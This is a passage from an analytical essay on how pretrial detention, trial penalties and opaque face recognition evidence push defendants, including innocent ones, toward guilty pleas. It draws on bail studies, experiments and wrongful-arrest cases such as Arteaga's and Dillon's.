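To get around the problem, economists have used the chance assignment of bail judges. In some courts, whichever judge or magistrate is on duty sets bail, and some set it much higher than others. Suppose a strict magistrate and a lenient one each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict one's decisions leave 500 in jail, and the lenient one's leave 300. If 530 of the strict magistrate's defendants are later convicted and 500 of the lenient one's, the 200 extra detentions produced 30 extra convictions. For people whose detention depended on which magistrate they drew,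 jail raised the chance of conviction by 15 percentage points. This reasoning works only if magistrates affect convictions solely through bail. The estimate also doesn't cover people whom every magistrate would release or every magistrate would detain.

Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, used rotating magistrates in this way and found that detention made a conviction 13% more likely. For example, if 50 of 100 defendants would be convicted after release, about 56 or 57 would be convicted after detention. The increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. Detention also added almost five months to the average incarceration sentence and $128 to the court fees. The effect on convictions was especially large for people with at most one previous arrest.

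In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) used the same method and also found that detention led to more convictions, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. They interpret this as a sign that detention weakens a defendant's bargaining position. The published version covers more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018).

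In a third study, Leslie and Pope examined almost a million arraignments in New York City from 2009 to 2013. Dervan and colleagues report that detained people pleaded guilty more often and accepted worse offers, and that many would have gone to trial if they had been free. The worse offers count against another explanation for the higher plea rate, that prosecutors were more generous to people in jail. The meta-analysis doesn't support that explanation either, since detained defendants were no more likely to have their charges reduced.

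In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) studied more than 380,000 minor criminal cases from 2008 to 2013 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They compared detained and released people with the same bail amount, offence, criminal history and personal characteristics, rather than relying on differences between judges. Detained people were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to receive a jail sentence. A separate analysis based on the timing of cases suggested that detention caused these differences. The study also found that using fewer controls, as earlier research had done, exaggerated the harm, so the 104% in the meta-analysis probably overestimates the effect of detention itself.

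Pleading guilty may be the quickest way out of jail for someone facing a minor charge. Legal scholar Josh Bowers, whom Dervan and Edkins quote, found that more than half of the misdemeanour convictions in his data led to no jail sentence. Of the jail sentences, 57% were for time already served, so more than three quarters of the people convicted had no further jail time to serve. Bowers argues that courts should not block such pleas, because an innocent person who would otherwise spend weeks in jail is better off taking the deal. This may well be right for the individual if contesting the charge means staying in jail. But a court or legislature can change how long people are jailed while they contest a charge, and Bowers's argument gives no reason to leave that unchanged.

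The bail studies show that detention produces guilty pleas in cases the prosecution would otherwise have lost or dropped. Some of those defendants must be innocent, but none of the studies could identify which ones, and nobody knows how many there are. A defendant who would have been acquitted may have committed the crime, and a witness who would have failed to appear at trial may have been telling the truth.

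In interviews, many defendants have said that the prospect of staying in a dirty and dangerous jail was enough to make them accept a plea, even while they maintained their innocence. Others feared losing a job or being away from their families. People may have reasons to deny guilt in an interview, but their accounts of why they pleaded fit the court data. The bail studies cannot separate the effect of these pressures from the harm detention does to a person's defence.

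The Evidence-Based Justice Lab asked roughly 20 lawyers in England and Wales what matters to adults deciding how to plead. The lawyers said some clients cared about the chance to avoid custody, and others about the time, cost and stress of a trial. The Lab says single parents and people with insecure work may feel this pressure more. Waiting for trial can therefore be hard on defendants who are at home on bail too.

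### People cleared after pleading guilty

The National Registry of Exonerations, which records people cleared of crimes in the United States since 1989, had identified more than 580 who had pleaded guilty by 2021, according to The Conversation. Guilty pleas made up 15% of the first 1,700 exonerations, and about 30% (48 of 161) of those added in 2021. Many were in drug cases. By the time of a 2015 report, 71 people had been cleared of drug crimes in Harris County since 2014, and all of them had pleaded guilty. The Registry says most did so because they faced months in jail before trial and years more if convicted, so both the wait and the trial penalty put pressure on them to plead guilty.

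These numbers prove that innocent people plead guilty, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. Dervan and Edkins give several reasons to think that most false pleas never lead to exoneration. DNA testing helps mainly with murder and rape, which are a small part of all crime. Someone who accepted a short sentence may be free long before an investigation could finish, and has less reason to start one. A guilty plea can also prevent a later challenge. The rising share of guilty pleas among exonerations could reflect a change in which convictions people review, rather than an increase in innocent people pleading guilty.

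Mass exonerations after police scandals avoid some of these problems, because officials review a whole group of convictions at once. In Tulia, Texas, 31 of 39 defendants had pleaded guilty to drug offences they did not commit. Russell Covey, a law professor, found that 77% of the innocent people in Tulia and a similar scandal in Los Angeles had pleaded guilty, compared with 88% of those who were not innocent. Dervan and Edkins see this as support for their experiment, in which most innocent students also took the deal. But Covey's percentages include only people who were convicted, by plea or at trial. If any innocent defendants were acquitted, the true plea rate among innocent people in those places was lower.

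### What a plea says about guilt

Defenders of plea bargaining can accept most of this evidence and reply that guilty people respond to the same pressures. Guilty people do usually respond more strongly than innocent people, and in the first cheating experiment nearly nine in ten guilty students took the deal. When pressure persuades guilty people to admit what they did, everyone avoids a trial, and if few of the accused are innocent, most guilty pleas will be true.

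The share of guilty pleas that are true depends on how many of the people offered a plea are guilty. Wilford, Gonzales and Khairalla (2024), in *When pleas precede evidence*, calculated this using an earlier simulation with 1,121 participants, in which 47.9% of guilty people and 13.7% of innocent people accepted a plea. At these rates, if half the people offered a plea are guilty, about 22% of those who accept are innocent. If 80% are guilty, about 7% of those who accept are innocent. If fewer than roughly 22% are guilty, most of the guilty pleas are false.

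Screening software can easily produce accusations that are wrong this often. In the benefit fraud example from the first section, the program correctly flagged 900 people and wrongly flagged 4,950. If each group conceded at the rates in the simulation, 431 guilty people and 678 innocent people would concede. About 61% of the concessions would be false, even though the guilty were more than three times as likely to concede. An agency that treated each concession as proof of a correct flag would therefore be wrong most of the time. The rates come from simulated theft and hit-and-run cases, so real benefit claimants may behave differently. But the same arithmetic applies whenever a system accuses far more innocent people than guilty ones.

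Wilford and colleagues use the chance that prosecutors could prove someone guilty as a stand-in for the chance that the person is guilty. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their percentages illustrate how the calculation works rather than provide estimates for real courts.

### Whether price matters more than evidence

One reading of the bail studies is that the type of evidence hardly matters. If people plead guilty to avoid months in jail and a much longer sentence after trial, they would do so whether the evidence was a face match, an eyewitness or a police officer's word. Giving defendants access to the software would change little as long as they still faced those consequences.

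Rearranging the formula shows that a person does better to concede once p, their perceived chance of losing, is above (C − W − T) / L. The table keeps the offer at 12 months and, for simplicity, sets the testing cost T at zero.

| Sentence after losing at trial | Waiting cost | Chance of losing above which conceding is better |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 | 67% |
| 60 months | 0 | 20% |
| 60 months | 6 months | 10% |
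| 60 months | 12 months | 0% |

In the first row, where a plea takes a third off the sentence, a match that raises p, the chance of losing, from 50% to 75% leads a person who would have contested to plead guilty instead. In the third row the same match makes no difference, because a person with a 50% chance of losing would already have pleaded guilty. In the last row even a very small chance of losing is enough to make a person plead guilty. The evidence can therefore matter a lot when the penalty for contesting is small, but hardly at all when it is large.

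The strongest support for the price view is that people whom magistrates detain plead guilty more often, even though the magistrates rotate by chance and so see equally strong evidence on average. The pandemic simulation gives the same result for people known to be innocent. As the formula predicts, Stevenson also found pronounced effects in types of case where the evidence tends to be weaker. People facing strong evidence mostly plead guilty whether or not they are detained, so detention has less effect on them, while people facing weak evidence would often contest if they were free. This finding supports the price view for people in jail, but it also implies that the strength of the evidence matters to people who are free.

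Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people decide whether to plead guilty almost entirely by what they stand to lose by contesting. Varying the trial penalty had no significant effect in the cheating experiments. Innocent and guilty people who stood to lose the same amount made different choices, and an adviser's recommendation changed the rate of false confessions from 4% to 58%. The effect of advice is especially relevant to evidence that people cannot test, because a lawyer who cannot judge a match has less basis for advising a client to fight it.

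The cheating experiment also included evidence that students could not test, though it was not designed to study this. The matching wrong answers were invented, and an innocent student could not discover this without seeing the other student's paper. The 4% figure was also misleading. It is the chance that two students each guessing at random among five options would agree on both questions, not the chance that a student with matching answers is innocent, which also depends on how many students cheat.

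Dervan and Edkins added the figure after students in early trials failed to see why matching answers suggested cheating. They also told students how often the board found people guilty, partly because participants in a pilot had been too optimistic. In that pilot, 9 of 28 innocent students (32%) took the deal, compared with 56% in the main experiment. The increase suggests that stronger apparent evidence and worse odds can make innocent people more likely to take a deal. But the pilot was small, and Dervan and Edkins did not randomly assign students to the pilot or the main experiment, so other differences could explain the increase.

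No study described here gave some innocent people evidence they could check and others the same evidence in a form they could not check. The bail research shows that the burden of contesting a charge matters a great deal, but it does not rule out that the kind of evidence matters too. These factors may also carry different weight outside the criminal courts. Someone who appeals against a benefit debt can often wait at home and does not risk a higher debt by losing, so their decision to appeal can depend more on the evidence and the cost of testing it. If the agency stops their payments until the appeal is over, their position is closer to that of a defendant in jail.

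## Perceived strength: how much weight machine evidence is given

The actual strength of a face match is how far it should change the odds that the person committed the crime. It depends on how often the software is wrong and how many faces it searched, and the accused rarely knows either. They decide whether to contest based on how convincing they find the match and how convincing they guess a jury, judge or appeal officer would find it, so its actual strength affects their decision only as far as it shapes those beliefs.

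An innocent robbery suspect knows that the match is wrong and mainly has to guess how much weight a jury will give it. A benefit claimant may not know whether the software is right, because that depends on payslips and rules from years ago. Her own opinion of the software may determine whether she appeals, before she has considered what an appeal officer would think.

### How evidence changes pleas

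The chance of losing mainly influenced innocent participants, both in the staged cheating accusations and in the hypothetical cases of Tor, Gazal-Ayal and Garcia. Guilty students conceded so often in the original version that their rate may have had little room to rise. Still, if real defendants behave the same way, evidence that looks stronger than it is will push innocent people towards a plea more than it pushes guilty people.

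Evidence may also affect whether people accept a plea without changing how likely they think they are to lose. Researchers put 239 adults through a simulated theft in which some were guilty and some innocent, and the case against them included either a confession or an eyewitness. More people took the plea offer when there was a confession, but the type of evidence made no difference to how strong they rated the case or how likely they thought a conviction was. This result is hard to reconcile with the shadow-of-trial model, in which evidence affects a plea only by changing p, the perceived chance of losing.

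A sample of 239 could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Or people may respond to what a confession means without working out a probability, as Helm's account of gist would suggest. A face match could work the same way, and lead people to plead guilty even when they rate their chances no worse than before.

Lawyers respond to evidence too. The survey of prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges described earlier also varied whether the case included a confession, an eyewitness identification or a DNA match. The evidence affected both respondents' willingness to make a plea deal and the size of the discount.

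Pezdek (2012), in *A Preliminary Study of How Plea Bargaining Decisions by Prosecution and Defense*, gave 46 prosecutors and 93 defence lawyers from eight Californian counties the same store robbery case, in which the only evidence was one eyewitness.

| Average estimate | Prosecutors | Defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defendant is guilty | 85% | 37% |
| Chance of a conviction at trial | 75% | 51% |
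| Chance of offering or recommending a plea bargain | 74% | 44% |

The defence lawyers Pezdek questioned thought the defendant was probably innocent, but they put their chance of winning at 49% on average, which implies that a jury was about as likely to convict as to acquit. When they advise a client on a plea, the jury's likely view matters more than their own.

The share of defence lawyers who would recommend a plea bargain rose from 58% to 70% when the witness added a small detail, that he had seen the robber in the neighbourhood a couple of times the previous summer. Such a remark is weak evidence. When Pezdek and Stolzenberg showed pupils yearbook photographs in an earlier study, the pupils recognised only 42% of former schoolmates as familiar and also called 23% of strangers familiar.

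In other versions, the witness and the defendant were of different races, which research has linked to more mistaken identifications. Defence lawyers lowered their estimate of guilt from 40% to 34%, while prosecutors stayed at 85%. Each lawyer read all four versions and could see which details changed, so the study may exaggerate these effects. In a national survey that Pezdek cites, defence lawyers also answered about ten of thirteen questions about eyewitnesses correctly, compared with six for prosecutors. A lawyer who has never seen a face recognition program's error rates cannot adjust an estimate of guilt for them in the same way.

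### Jurors and algorithms

Machine evidence gets extra weight if people trust it more than they would trust a human who is wrong equally often. Opinion surveys alone cannot show this. In a 2008 survey by Lieberman and colleagues, students and jury members rated DNA evidence as about 95% accurate and eyewitnesses as 66% accurate. But DNA typing is more reliable than eyewitness testimony, so these ratings may be sensible.

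A better test keeps the human evidence the same and adds machine evidence. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, gave 569 American adults testimony from a fictional trial for attempted robbery, in which only a bullet linked the defendant to the crime. A firearms examiner said that the bullet matched the defendant's gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. For 259 participants, an algorithm had also scored the bullet comparison between 0 and 1, and the score always supported the examiner's conclusion.

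After a match, 62% of participants voted to convict, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after a non-match. Adding the algorithm did not detectably change how reliable or credible they found the evidence, and made little difference to how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty. They also did not seem to mistake the match score for the probability of guilt, an error the researchers had feared they would make.

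This is only weak evidence that people don't give algorithmic evidence extra weight. About 89% of participants put the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories for reliability, which left little room for the algorithm to raise their ratings. An expert also explained how the algorithm worked and its limits. A defendant who learns only that "the computer found a match" may react differently.

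Jurors may also struggle to tell strong machine evidence from weak. Rogers and Vanderplas describe an experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich with software that compares fingerprints. Jurors saw a figure for how many times more likely the similarity between two prints was if they came from the same person, and this figure ranged from 10 to 100,000. Jurors who saw high figures were not significantly more convinced that the defendant had left the print than those who saw low ones. Other research found that mock jurors were more confident of guilt when the crime was more serious, whatever the evidence. A defendant on a serious charge therefore cannot rely on a jury to give a weak score less weight.

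### Seeing the machine's answer first

Software has a clearer influence on people who compare faces themselves. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. For three quarters of the pairs, participants also saw a prediction from a face recognition program that was right about 93% of the time. The predictions generally improved their performance, but when a prediction was wrong, participants often followed it and did worse than they had with no help.

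Participants' performance on these pairs did not differ significantly whether the program's stated accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. In a later experiment, a similarity rating made participants more certain of their answers but did not help them reject wrong predictions. The wrong predictions were real mistakes the program had made on just 14 pairs of faces. People may have found those pairs difficult too. If so, the predictions did less harm than the comparison suggests.

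Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, avoided this problem by assigning scores at random. They showed 149 people a robber's face beside three candidates whom software had supposedly selected, all presumably innocent. Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with a score of 84. Yet they were no more likely to identify the high scorer as the robber. About 74% of participants picked one of the three, so the main danger may be the list of candidates rather than the scores.

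In a second task, participants saw random biographical details about the candidates instead of scores. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes. The participants were not trained examiners, but professional examiners have also made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches.

A jury may not realise that the software influenced these human judgements. An officer who has seen a high score may sincerely testify that two faces look alike, and the jury may then count the officer and the software as two independent sources. One person's guilty plea can also affect the evidence against somebody else. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study by Dror and Hampikian in which DNA analysts who knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain reached different opinions about a mixed sample than analysts who didn't know.

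People defer to machines only some of the time. Kokje and colleagues review studies in which people resisted algorithmic advice, for example because they considered themselves experts, and others in which they preferred it to human advice, for example on difficult tasks. In a face-matching study by Howard and colleagues, participants trusted their own judgement most, then AI, then other people, but the source of the advice did not affect their performance.

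Public opinion is similarly mixed. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests* covered surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Many respondents doubted the technology's accuracy, particularly in Britain, while Americans were more willing to accept it as evidence in court. Defendants who distrust a face match gain bargaining power from that distrust only if they expect the jury to distrust the match too.

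### From weight to concession

No published experiment appears to have offered people a plea or an appeal and varied whether the evidence came from a machine or a person. The claim that automated evidence makes people more likely to concede is therefore an inference from two findings, that evidence affects pleas and that software affects how people judge faces.

Research on confessions gives some reason for caution, because evidence that looks damning does not always produce an admission. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which false evidence had no effect on confession rates. In another, by Smalarz and colleagues, guilty participants were less likely to confess when an interrogator falsely claimed to have an eyewitness. Both experiments measured confessions, though, and confessing is different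 from accepting a plea offer.

Researchers could test the inference by adapting existing experiments. Wilford and Wells (2018), in *Bluffed by the dealer*, compared pleas with confessions among innocent and guilty participants, and bluffed some of them about the evidence. A new version could present some participants with a software match and others with an eyewitness identification. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025) sets out a mock trial that compares face recognition with eyewitness and other physical evidence, but participants give a verdict rather than a plea.

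If machine evidence does get extra weight, this will matter most where the penalty for contesting is small. In the earlier example of a £600 benefit debt, an appeal that costs £350 is worthwhile if the chance of losing is below about 42%. A claimant who expects the appeal officer to question the software and puts the chance of losing at 35% should appeal, while one who expects the officer to trust it and puts the chance at 60% should pay the debt.

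### Searching a million faces

Suppose police search a gallery of a million photographs with software that wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The search should return about ten innocent people. If it also returns the culprit, there are eleven candidates, so a match alone points to the culprit about one time in eleven. This is the best case, because the culprit's photograph may not be in the gallery. If the search has only an even chance of returning the culprit, the figure falls to about one in 21.

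The vendor could truthfully say that the software is right about 99.999% of pairs of different people. A defendant who hears this may think that only one match in 100,000 is wrong, when in fact at least ten in eleven are wrong. Matches are wrong this often because the gallery is so large. With the same software and a gallery of 1,000 people that included the culprit, about 99% of matches would be right.

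Many people find this calculation difficult. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a study in which Koehler asked people how many members of a population of 500,000 would match a DNA profile, given the proportion who match. About 61% answered correctly when the proportion was stated as a frequency, and 42% when it was stated as a probability.

Police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search of Michigan driving licence photographs. Kovera (2024), in *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera*, called the search high-risk because the database was huge and full of innocent people. She noted that no other specific evidence linked Williams to the crime. She also said the technology is more likely to mismatch a Black face than a white one, so a match with a Black suspect is weaker evidence.

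Prosecutors who offered all eleven candidates a deal could not rely on guilty pleas to find the culprit. If the candidates accepted at the rates in the simulation that Wilford and colleagues used, only about a quarter of the guilty pleas would come from the culprit.

Independent evidence can make a match much more reliable. If police knew that the culprit had been near the store that evening, and only one in 50 of the innocent candidates would have been there by chance, the expected number of false candidates would fall from ten to 0.2. A match with someone who was near the store would then be right about 83% of the time, provided the search had returned the culprit.

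### The case for machine evidence

The usual alternative to software is a human witness, who may be much worse. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, showed 237 people six videos of real crimes and then asked them to find the culprit in a lineup of six photographs. Each lineup contained either the culprit or an innocent person who looked similar. FaceNet, an open-source face recognition program, compared frames from the same videos with the same photographs.

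| | Picked the culprit | Picked the innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| People, clear video | 34% | 15% |
| Software, clear video | 43% | 11% |
| People, unclear video | 24% | 28% |
| Software, unclear video | 39% | 15% |

If half of all lineups contained the culprit, about 72% of the suspects the software picked from unclear videos would be guilty, compared with 46% of those people picked. The matches with the highest similarity scores were all correct. This suggests that a high score can make a match much better evidence than the gallery example implies, because that example treated all eleven candidates alike.

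The comparison favoured the software in one respect, because people had to remember a face while the program could compare the images directly. Real witnesses also rely on memory, so the result is still relevant to policing. But the test used only six videos, and the software had to choose among six photographs rather than a million.

Other research supports the software. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) reports on a study that compared commercial and open-source programs with 4,000 people. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, said that the best AI was now as good as the best human experts, and that much of the population was not very good at recognising faces.

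Repeatability is another advantage. A program with fixed settings gives the same result for the same images, so an expert for either side can repeat the comparison. A witness's memory can change, and the original cannot be recovered.

More accurate identification should mean fewer false accusations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to face recognition as of March 2026. Eyewitness errors have contributed to most of the convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. These figures do not give comparable error rates, because police have relied on witnesses for far longer and the arrest count covers only mistakes that somebody discovered. Still, they suggest that relying on witnesses instead of face recognition would not protect innocent people.

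A witness may also be a poor check on a face match. Suppose police put one of the eleven candidates from the gallery search in a lineup, and the witness performs like the participants in Kleider-Offutt's experiment. If the witness had a clear view, an identification would raise the chance that the candidate is the culprit from 9% to only about 18%. If the view was unclear, an identification would lower the chance to about 8%, because participants picked the look-alike more often than the culprit. The false matches from a million faces may resemble the culprit even more closely than the experiment's look-alikes did.

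Machine evidence can also clear people. DNA evidence helped clear Chris Ochoa and David Vasquez, and ordinary computer records of payments or journeys can provide an alibi. Jurors seem willing to believe such evidence, since only 5% of participants in the bullet experiment voted to convict after a non-match.

A face search that finds no match is harder to interpret. New Jersey investigators found no match when they first searched for the robber in Arteaga's case. This would have counted in Arteaga's favour only if his photograph was in their database and the software could have recognised him from the footage.

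### When accuracy helps the innocent

Better software accuses fewer innocent people, but it can make things worse for those it still accuses, because courts have more reason to trust it.

Suppose an old method wrongly accuses 100 people a year and a new one wrongly accuses only 10. As in the earlier prison example, each defendant chooses between 12 months for a guilty plea and the risk of 60 at trial, and does better to plead guilty once the chance of conviction passes 15%. Under the old method, judges and juries know that mistakes are common, so an innocent defendant has a 10% chance of conviction. All 100 go to trial, and juries convict 10. Under the new method, juries trust the result, and the chance of conviction rises to 50%. All 10 plead guilty, so there are still 10 wrongful convictions even though the new method makes a tenth as many mistakes.

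The new method is still an improvement, since 90 people avoid an accusation and the other 10 serve 12 months instead of 60. But no trial exposes the remaining mistakes, so the software's record looks perfect and the next jury has even more reason to trust it. If the chance of conviction had risen only to 14%, all 10 would have contested the accusation, and juries would have convicted one or two of them.

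How accuracy affects people who are still accused therefore depends on whether they can show that their case is one of the rare errors. An alibi can show this without anyone examining the software. Rerunning the same program on the same images will repeat the mistake, and the repeated result may look like confirmation. A different program could be more useful, since Roddel reports that AI models often disagree with one another, but the defendant would need the original images to try one.

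## Opacity: hidden, secret and untestable evidence

Evidence is opaque when the person facing it cannot find out how the accuser used it, how it works or how reliable it is. For example, a defendant who wants to rerun a face search with a different program must know that the police ran a search and have the image they used. Any of four things may be missing, and they affect different parts of the decision to contest. As before, contesting costs p × L + W + T, where p is the perceived chance of losing, L is the loss, W is the waiting cost and T is the testing cost.

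| What the person lacks | Example | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the accuser used software | A face search that police do not mention | p stays high, because nobody challenges the search |
| Knowledge of how the software works | A vendor keeps its code secret | T and W rise while the person fights for access |
| The means to test the result | Police did not keep the image or the other candidates | No amount of spending on tests can lower p |
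| A measured error rate | Nobody has tested the software on images this poor | p becomes a guess |

A vendor may publish its error rates but keep its code secret, and a police force may use open-source software but delete the image it searched with. Missing information of this kind does not change the plea offer or the sentence after a trial, so the pressure it puts on defendants to plead guilty is in addition to the trial penalty.

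A court can order prosecutors to disclose information they have kept secret, but they can't disclose an error rate that nobody has measured. Researchers often test face recognition programs, but the result of a police search also depends on which still an officer chooses, how they edit it and which candidate they pick. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* cites a report by Clare Garvie, who found no peer-reviewed study of how reliable these programs are when police use them.

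An unknown error rate could make a court more sceptical, but it can also count against the defendant. In *Geiger v. State*, a 2017 Maryland case that began with a photo on a fake driving licence, the appeal court wrote that there was "no suggestion" that such searches were not "perfectly reliable investigative tools".

### Searches that nobody mentions

Rouse, a legal scholar, uses the term "witness-washing" for using a witness's identification to hide the role of software. An officer uses software to search a database for faces similar to the suspect's and puts one of the results in a photo lineup. A witness picks it out, and the prosecution presents that choice as an ordinary identification without mentioning the search.

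In the Florida case *Lynch v. State*, for example, undercover detectives in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine in 2015 and photographed the seller. An analyst ran the picture through face recognition software, which returned a photo of Willie Lynch with one star beneath it. She sent the detectives his photo and criminal history. When Lynch's lawyer questioned her under oath, she did not know how many stars were possible or what the one star meant.

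At trial, Rouse recounts, one detective testified that he had obtained Lynch's name "through investigation" and then recognised him in a "known database". Both detectives identified Lynch in court, and the jury convicted him. Lynch knew about the search only because Florida lets defendants question witnesses before trial, which is rare in American criminal cases.

Lynch appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have given him the photos of the other people the software had returned. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence if it could have changed the outcome. The appeal court rejected his claim in 2018, partly because the jury had compared the seller's photo with Lynch himself. It also reasoned that he could not show the other people looked like the seller, although he had never received their photos.

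Those photos could have mattered, as a case described by Rouse suggests. A court wrongly convicted Richard Jones of armed robbery in 2000. Other prisoners kept telling him that he looked like a man named Richard Amos. When lawyers showed the original witness photos of both men side by side, the witness could not tell them apart. A court overturned the conviction after Jones had spent nearly two decades in prison. Jones learned about Amos by luck, but every face search produces a list of lookalikes.

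A defence lawyer also needs to know about a search to judge how much an identification proves. Suppose a witness is as accurate as the participants in Kleider-Offutt's experiment who saw a clear video. If other evidence gave an even chance that the suspect was the culprit, an identification would raise that chance to 69%. For a suspect found through the earlier search of a million faces, the same identification would leave the chance at only 18%. A lawyer who does not know about the search may mistake the second case for the first and advise a guilty plea.

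Rouse estimates that prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases in this way, but accepts that nobody can currently count them. The New York Police Department ran at least 22,000 face searches between 2016 and 2019, and the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, reported 8,000 a month. Yet appeal courts had considered the technology in only three cases since police began using it in 2001. These figures show that courts rarely examine face searches, but they are not enough to estimate how many are hidden, because many searches lead to no arrest and defendants who plead guilty seldom appeal, even if they knew about the search.

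### Trade secrets

Sometimes the defendant knows about the software, but its maker will not explain it. A trade secret is information, such as a program's source code, that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Many American states recognise a trade-secret privilege, which lets the owner keep such information out of court unless this would conceal a fraud or cause injustice. In a California murder case, the company behind TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, refused to give the program's source code to the defendant, Martell Chubbs. An appeal court upheld the refusal in 2015 because he had not shown that he needed the code to test the result.

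Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that the trade secret privilege should not exist in criminal cases. A judge can already order the defence to keep the information confidential and use it only for the case, and a defendant is not usually a business rival. Wexler also expects companies to claim more secrecy than they need when a court will protect it. Requiring defendants to prove that they need the information is also a problem, because they may not be able to explain what is wrong with a program until they have seen it.

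A company might answer that confidentiality orders can fail, and that reading source code is not the best way to measure how often a program is wrong. The second point has some force for face recognition. Modern programs learn from large sets of photographs, so running one on faces whose identities are known would reveal more about its errors than reading its code. But this is a reason to let the defence run the program. If the company refuses that and also withholds the code, the defendant has no way to test the program.

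Police may also have promised to keep a product secret. The New Jersey Monitor reports that some face recognition companies make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a court ordered the New York Police Department to release records about its use of the technology. The records showed that the department had used Clearview AI, which New Jersey's attorney general had banned in 2020. A non-disclosure agreement does not override a court order, but someone has to go to court to get one.

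Getting access to the software takes time as well as money. In the earlier prison example, hiring an expert reduced the expected time in prison from contesting to 9 months, compared with a plea offer of 12. If getting access meant another six months in jail, the expected total would rise to 15 months, and the defendant would do better to plead guilty. A defendant on bail who could continue working during those six months might still contest.

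### Arteaga's appeal and plea

Arteaga's case in New Jersey shows how secrecy and detention can combine. An employee hit with a pistol during the robbery had described the robber as a Hispanic man in a black hat. State investigators found no match but offered to search again if the detectives sent a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to New York, where Arteaga's photo was on file because of two old convictions for offences other than robbery.

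In May 2022 the trial judge refused to order disclosure of the details Arteaga's lawyer had requested. Arteaga appealed and won thirteen months later. Judge Hany Mawla wrote that without the details, nobody could tell whether the evidence would help clear Arteaga. But the court was less willing to question the lineup. Rouse notes that the court considered the police's reason for including Arteaga's photo irrelevant to whether the lineup procedure was unfairly suggestive.

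Prosecutors did not appeal, so the ruling became binding law in New Jersey. When they failed to supply the details, they mainly cited jurisdiction, not trade secrecy. Arteaga pleaded guilty and left jail that November after nearly four years. He told the New Jersey Monitor that he could bear his own suffering but had to go home when he saw how it was affecting his children.

His detention is enough to explain that final decision. A full report on the software would have changed the decision only if it had persuaded prosecutors to drop the charges or a judge to release him.

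Secrecy mattered more earlier in the case. Arteaga had to spend thirteen months on an appeal that would have been unnecessary if prosecutors had handed over the details when his lawyer asked. Those details might have revealed a poor image, a heavily edited still or a long list of other candidates, any of which could have lowered his chance of conviction. They might also have made the match look stronger.

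Secrecy prolonged Arteaga's case, and detention made the delay much harder to bear. If he had been free on bail, the same secrecy would have given him less reason to plead guilty, because he could have waited at home and asked the judge to enforce the ruling or exclude the identifications. If he had been in jail but received the details in the first few months, he would at least have known how strong the match was before detention became the main pressure on him.

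Nijeer Parks also faced a false match, in New Jersey, but he spent only ten days in jail, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that lists earlier wrongful arrests. Parks considered pleading guilty despite his innocence, but he was at home while he decided and had the receipt from the money transfer. The two cases differ in both the hardship of waiting and the independent evidence available, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

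### Recent wrongful arrests

More recent cases show how long it can take to correct a false match even when the person has good evidence. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, brought the Florida lawsuit for Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to the complaint, an officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with the blurry photo. The sergeant reported a "93% match" with Dillon.

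That figure was the software's measure of how similar two images were, not the chance that they showed the same person. The complaint also alleges that the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they scored. So the investigator could see the score but had no way to judge it, the same problem a defendant would later have.

The restaurant manager, who had been too busy to follow what happened between the man and the girl, picked Dillon's photo and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Police never showed the photos to the girl. They checked licence plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after, but the complaint alleges that the investigator left this out of his warrant application. He also left out that the manager knew the man as a regular customer. Dillon spent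 a night in jail in August 2024, borrowed money for bail and hired a lawyer for several thousand dollars. He pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after his arrest.

Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, spent much longer in jail. A man in Jacksonville had bought a stolen car, and the sheriff's office found an "85%" face match between Richardson and the seller. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports that the buyer and his brother, who had each spent about half an hour with the seller, picked Richardson from photo lineups. Richardson's timesheets proved he had been at work. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, his lawyer tried for months to present that evidence. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026,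 Richardson had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

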